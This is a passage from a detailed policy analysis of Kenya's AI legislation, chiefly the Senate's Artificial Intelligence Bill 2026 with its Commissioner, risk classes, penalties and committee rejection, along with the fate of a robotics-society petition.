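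Some of these provisions may be older than the criticism, and there is no direct evidence that RSK wrote them in response to it. They also answer it only in part. A strategy written under the Act would come after the law it was meant to justify, and the consultation is about a sandbox, not about whether to create the proposed Society. The later version includes a promise to include "all Kenyans" but does not specifically mention women, another of Mutua's concerns.

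### How the petition ended

The Public Petitions Committee finished with Petition 75 on 3 December 2025, two days before the Assembly's long recess began. The National Assembly's *Votes and Proceedings* (2025) records that the committee's vice-chair laid reports on five petitions that afternoon. The petitions were Sagwe's, the geophysicists' request for a law on their profession, and three about land.

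Members gave notice of five motions to adopt reports that day, but none covered the report on Petition 75. The National Assembly's petitions tracker, updated to 20 August 2026, still showed no such notice. It recorded that the committee's report had been tabled and forwarded to the petitioner, and marked the petition "Concluded".

That word does not mean that the committee rejected the draft. The tracker also uses it for the petition to ban TikTok, whose report the House adopted, and for a petition about aircraft safety that its sponsor withdrew. The entry would look the same whether the committee had backed a law, passed the matter to a ministry or advised against going further. Neither the tracker nor the record of the sitting gives the committee's findings, the evidence it took or its recommendation.

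The long delay does not show hostility to RSK either, because other groups' reports were also late. The bankers' report, due on the same day as RSK's, came almost 19 months late, and the geophysicists' came more than 22 months late. Neither entry shows a notice of adoption.

No MP appears to have sponsored the draft since the committee reported. The list of published bills kept by Kenya Law, the state's law-reporting service, shows no robotics society bill between late November 2025 and 20 February 2026. This is not conclusive, because a member could have submitted a proposal that was never published, or a bill could have been published later. Bills on architects and quantity surveyors appeared in February 2026, so Parliament was still receiving proposals about professions. The list also includes an Artificial Intelligence Bill dated 19 February, but that bill is separate from RSK's draft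 and regulates AI systems instead of the people who build them.

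## The 2025 motion and the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026

The National Assembly adopted a motion on AI from Marianne Kitany, the MP for Aldai, on 10 April 2025, almost eight months before its Public Petitions Committee finished with RSK's petition. The motion, reproduced in Mzalendo (2025), urged the ICT ministry to write a regulatory framework and ethical guidelines for AI and to run a public awareness programme. Kitany's reasons included fake news, job losses, autonomous weapons and the manipulation of financial markets. The motion did not ask for AI workers to be licensed.

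Kitany's motion recorded the opinion of one chamber. It did not bind the government and set no deadline. Some of the work was already under way, since the government had launched its National AI Strategy 2025–2030 in March 2025, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. The ministry began drafting a national AI policy that November. Neither document has the force of law. According to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the strategy itself acknowledges that Kenya has no dedicated AI law.

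Kitany was also drafting a bill at the time, but there is no sign that it was ever published or that the government published its own. In July 2026, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described three strands of official work on AI: the strategy, changes to the cybercrime law, and a Senate bill. John Kiarie's ICT Committee had promised laws on emerging technologies in February 2024. When Kiarie spoke at a parliamentary webinar in September 2026, participants were still discussing whether Kenya needed new legislation, according to Capital FM's *Kiarie seeks tougher safeguards as AI takes root in Kenya* (2026).

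The Senate's bill came from Karen Nyamu, a senator nominated by her party rather than elected by a county, and is dated 19 February 2026. Thirteen days before that date, the High Court issued an order in an urgent case about AI, according to iAfrica. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk systems threatened rights such as privacy and equality.

### The AI Commissioner

The Senate AI Bill would regulate AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them, but nobody would need a licence to work in the field. The law firm Oraro reproduces the bill clause by clause, with comments, in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, and the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) summarises it.

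The regulator would be an AI Commissioner with a staffed office. The Public Service Commission, which recruits for the civil service, would advertise the post, publish the names of applicants, interview the shortlist in public and send the President three names in order of merit. The President would nominate one for Parliament's approval. Candidates would need a master's degree in a relevant field, which includes law and ethics, and ten years' experience both in that kind of work and in management. The Commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once. RSK's draft had no procedure for choosing its first office bearers.

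The bill has weaker safeguards for removal. Under clause 9 the President may dismiss the AI Commissioner on the recommendation of the Cabinet Secretary for ICT, the responsible minister, without Parliament's involvement. The grounds are serious violation of the law, gross misconduct, incapacity, incompetence and bankruptcy. Anyone may complain to the Public Service Commission, which investigates and makes a recommendation to the minister. The AI Commissioner must receive written reasons and a chance to reply. But the bill does not require the minister to follow the Public Service Commission's findings, and it is unclear whether the minister could act without a complaint.

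This matters because the AI Commissioner would also supervise the government's own AI. Ministries and counties would have to comply with the law, and the AI Commissioner would review their risk assessments. An AI Commissioner who found fault with the ICT ministry's systems would depend on the head of that ministry to stay in office. Members of Kenya's constitutional commissions are better protected, since the President can remove them only after a tribunal has investigated. Oraro thinks clause 9 could prevent arbitrary dismissal if the government applies it well, and asks for a high standard of proof and an open process. The firm also points out that the bill doesn't provide for an acting AI Commissioner while the post is vacant.

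The AI Commissioner could enter premises on reasonable notice, inspect systems and data, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose administrative fines. People in policy circles call the office the "digital sheriff", according to TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). People who disagreed with a decision would appeal through a mechanism set up by the office itself.

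The bill creates only the AI Commissioner's office and an Advisory Committee, which has members from government, the counties, business and civil society. Some summaries, including HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), also describe an "Artificial Intelligence Authority", which is not in the bill. Later reports say this Authority would set standards and run test schemes, but the bill gives those jobs to the AI Commissioner. HapaKenya also lists fines based on a company's turnover, which are not in the bill either. They may come from the EU's AI Act, which does have them. The bill leaves the size of administrative fines to regulations, so a minister might be able to tie them to turnover later.

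### Risk classes and duties

Clause 25 sorts AI systems into four classes:

- Unacceptable risk covers systems that pose "severe threats". The bill prohibits them.
- High risk covers systems used in critical sectors, including health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.
- Limited risk covers systems with moderate risks.
- Minimal risk covers systems with negligible risks.

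The AI Commissioner would classify systems, but the minister would define the classes in regulations and could make exceptions to the ban on unacceptable systems. The bill gives no example of an unacceptable system, so nobody could be sure what was banned until the regulations existed. RSK's later version names some, such as social scoring.

The definition of a high-risk system has a similar gap. Clause 2 requires "significant risks" to health, safety, rights or welfare, while clause 25 refers to whole sectors. A school timetable app, for example, is used in education but poses no such risk. The regulations would have to specify which test applies.

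Most of the bill's duties fall on providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Before deployment, they must assess risks and effects on human rights and put safeguards in place, including human oversight. They must be able to explain how the system reaches its decisions, protect it against attack, and keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years. The AI Commissioner would list high-risk systems in a public register.

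Other duties apply whatever the level of risk. Anyone who provides or deploys an AI system must tell users and affected people what it does, how automated it is, what its limits are and how the supplier deals with bias. Read literally, this duty applies even to spam filters. Clause 32 also requires designers to build systems that enhance human abilities "rather than" replacing them, which would be hard for the maker of any labour-saving product to do.

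If a system is "likely to impact employment", the provider or deployer must assess how many jobs it might displace and work with public agencies on measures such as retraining. The bill sets no minimum size, so a shop that buys a chatbot to answer customers could need an assessment.

The bill's main help for new firms is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test scheme that the AI Commissioner would run. Projects that serve national priorities would come first. But the bill does not exempt participants from the duties for high-risk systems, and breaking a sandbox's conditions would be a crime.

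### Offences and penalties

The bill has two levels of punishment, and both allow for prison.

| Maximum penalty | Offences |
|---|---|
| KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both | Using a prohibited system; deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment or safeguards; breaking sandbox conditions; skipping a workforce assessment; harmful misuse of AI in the public sector; harmful use of a person's likeness without consent |
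| KSh 1 million, six months in prison, or both | Failing to make the required disclosures; breaching ethical guidelines in a way that causes bias, discrimination or harm; obstructing the AI Commissioner, which includes failing to submit a required report |

The higher fine is five times the maximum fine for working without a licence under RSK's draft, but the prison term is the same. A company's directors and officers are also guilty if they knew of its offence and did not take proper care to prevent it.

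The likeness offence targets deepfakes, AI-generated media that show people doing or saying things they never did. It covers anyone who makes or distributes AI content using a person's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or a breach of privacy. That could include a private person who forwards a fake video or a cartoonist who uses AI to mock a politician. The minister may make exceptions for "legitimate uses", but the bill itself does not protect satire or journalism. The government has reason to want a rule like this before the 2027 election. Raymond Omollo, the principal secretary for internal security, warned of growing attempts to manipulate public opinion online, according to Ngugi's July article.

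Careless drafting could make these provisions harder to enforce. The offences are in clause 35, but the penalties apply to a person who commits an offence "under section 34", which deals with public bodies and creates no offences. The workforce offence also cites the wrong clause. One budget provision refers to the "Data Commissioner" instead of the AI Commissioner, which suggests the drafters copied it from data protection law. These errors are easier to correct than the faults in RSK's draft, because the intended meaning is clear.

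### The crop-disease firm under the Senate bill

The two founders in Nakuru would need no licence to sell their app. They would be its provider, because they develop it and market it under their own name. Since agriculture is a listed sector, the app would probably count as high-risk, although they could argue that a wrong diagnosis of a maize leaf is not a "significant" danger. If that argument failed, they would have to:

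- assess the app's risks and its effects on human rights before launch, and give a qualified person some way to review or correct its advice;
- be able to explain how the app reaches a diagnosis;
- take measures to keep it accurate and secure;
- keep the farmers' photographs, the training data, the diagnoses and the performance figures for five years;
- tell farmers that the diagnosis is automated, where it tends to fail and what the firm has done about bias;
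- follow the Data Protection Act where they handle personal data;
- send the AI Commissioner a compliance report every year.

They might also need a workforce assessment if the app could replace agricultural advisers.

Launching without the risk assessment would expose them to the higher penalty: a fine of up to KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both. Leaving out the information for farmers or failing to send the yearly report carries the lower penalty. Poor record-keeping is not a listed offence, but the AI Commissioner could fine them or order them to correct it.

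The records would be especially hard to keep if the founders had adapted a free, open-source model. They could keep the leaf photographs they added, but they might never have seen the millions of images used to train the original model. Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, raised this difficulty for Kenyan developers, including those in agriculture. The bill does not specify whether records of only the data a firm added would be enough.

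The farmers might have duties too. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a "personal non-professional capacity". Someone who grows maize for sale is using the app for business, so on a literal reading, that farmer would need a risk assessment before using it. Nyamu surely did not intend this, and a regulation or an amendment could rule it out.

The bill is still better for farmers than RSK's licence in one respect, because it requires the firm to work on the app's accuracy. A farmer could also complain to the AI Commissioner about a harmful diagnosis. But the bill creates no right to compensation, so a farmer who lost a harvest would still have to sue under the general law. The answer to Robert Pukose's question about who pays for a surgical robot's mistake would be the same as in 2023.

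### The sponsor's case and the criticism

Nyamu argues that the data protection and science Acts leave gaps. The crop app falls into one of them, since its errors need not involve personal data. According to Nyarangi, the new office is meant to oversee risks, teach the public about AI and bring Kenya into line with the EU's AI Act and the national strategy.

The most common objection is cost. A critic quoted in The Standard's *Kenya's AI bill explained* complained that the bill brings penalties but "does nothing to help us innovate". The bill does provide for sandboxes, but it offers no money and no lighter rules for small firms. A bank can have its compliance staff write the assessments and yearly reports, while the founders in Nakuru would have to write them themselves or pay a consultant.

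The bill's vague wording makes the cost harder to predict. HapaKenya's *Kenya's proposed AI bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) reports complaints that the provisions are too vague, punitive or bureaucratic. The offence of breaching ethical guidelines is the clearest example of vagueness. Oraro describes the guidelines as non-binding, yet a breach that results in bias is punishable with six months in prison. The AI Commissioner would write the guidelines after the bill became law, so Parliament would be creating a crime without knowing what it covered. Oraro nevertheless considers the punishments proportionate, but it asks for clear definitions of each risk class, with examples, and for public comment on draft regulations. Those changes would help more than lowering the fines, since even a small fine is unfair if people cannot tell what the law forbids.

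The bill also borrows heavily from the EU, and an opinion piece in The Standard, *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, warns that it imports burdens designed for much richer economies. In some ways the bill is stricter than the EU's Act, which mostly classifies specific uses as high-risk, such as credit scoring and sifting job applications. The Act does not treat farming as a whole as high-risk, and it sets no prison terms. If the bill had followed the Act more closely, the crop-disease firm would have been spared most of its duties.

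Other critics think Kenya has enough regulators. A letter in Mwanaspoti, *Why proposed law on AI is counterproductive*, calls the bill another layer on an overburdened system. Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* argues that the AI Commissioner would duplicate the work of bodies such as the Central Bank. The bill partly addresses this by letting the AI Commissioner delegate powers to another statutory regulator, so the Central Bank could handle lending software. But delegation would be optional, and the bill has no rule for conflicting orders from two regulators. Oraro wants the law to set the boundary between the AI Commissioner's powers and those of the Data Commissioner and the cybercrime agencies.

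### Whether the Senate could start such a bill

Under the Constitution, a money bill can begin only in the National Assembly. Article 114 defines the term broadly to include bills that deal with charges on public funds or the appropriation or receipt of public money. The AI Commissioner's office would depend mainly on money allocated by the National Assembly, and its salaries and pensions would be a permanent public cost.

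Parliament's digest classes the bill as an "Ordinary Bill". The best argument for that view is that the bill sets aside no money. The Assembly would decide each year how much to give, and could give nothing. Recent practice also supports the Senate's side, since Beth Syengo's cotton bill, which would create a public board, passed all its stages there in 2023. But the digest has no legal status, according to a note in it, and the definition could cover a clause on where an office gets its funds. Once a bill reaches the National Assembly, its Speaker's opinion is the one that matters, so the objection could have stopped the bill after the Senate had passed it.

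The bill also concerns county governments, as any Senate bill must. Counties would have to follow the law when they use AI, their governors would nominate two members of the Advisory Committee, and farming and health care are largely county responsibilities.

### The committee's recommendation

The bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026 and went to the Senate ICT committee, whose report was due on 2 May. Ngugi reported that the committee took public comments until 5 May, three days after the deadline. On 10 August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) still showed the bill awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote.

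In October the committee opposed the bill. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, it found the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry, and feared that they would drive local developers out. The article repeats the mistakes about an AI Authority and turnover fines, but the committee's objections still apply to the bill's actual text.

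Whitehead (2026) reported a more basic reason on 4 December in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, because legislation should wait for a national AI policy. Alex Gakuru had made much the same complaint about RSK's draft in 2024. Some senators had also been considering an AI policy before the bill's first reading, and Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026) includes a motion of 26 March asking the ministry for a policy to promote AI.

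Senators could have dealt with the October objections by amendment, for example by cutting the fines or taking low-risk farming tools out of the high-risk class, but they cannot supply a missing policy that way. Waiting is sensible for the choice of regulator, which is difficult to reverse. It is harder to justify for deepfakes, because the election is less than a year away and a short provision creating a separate offence would not need a new office.

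The committee can only recommend, and no vote by the full Senate had been reported by early December. If senators neither pass nor reject the bill, it will lapse when this Parliament's term ends in August 2027.
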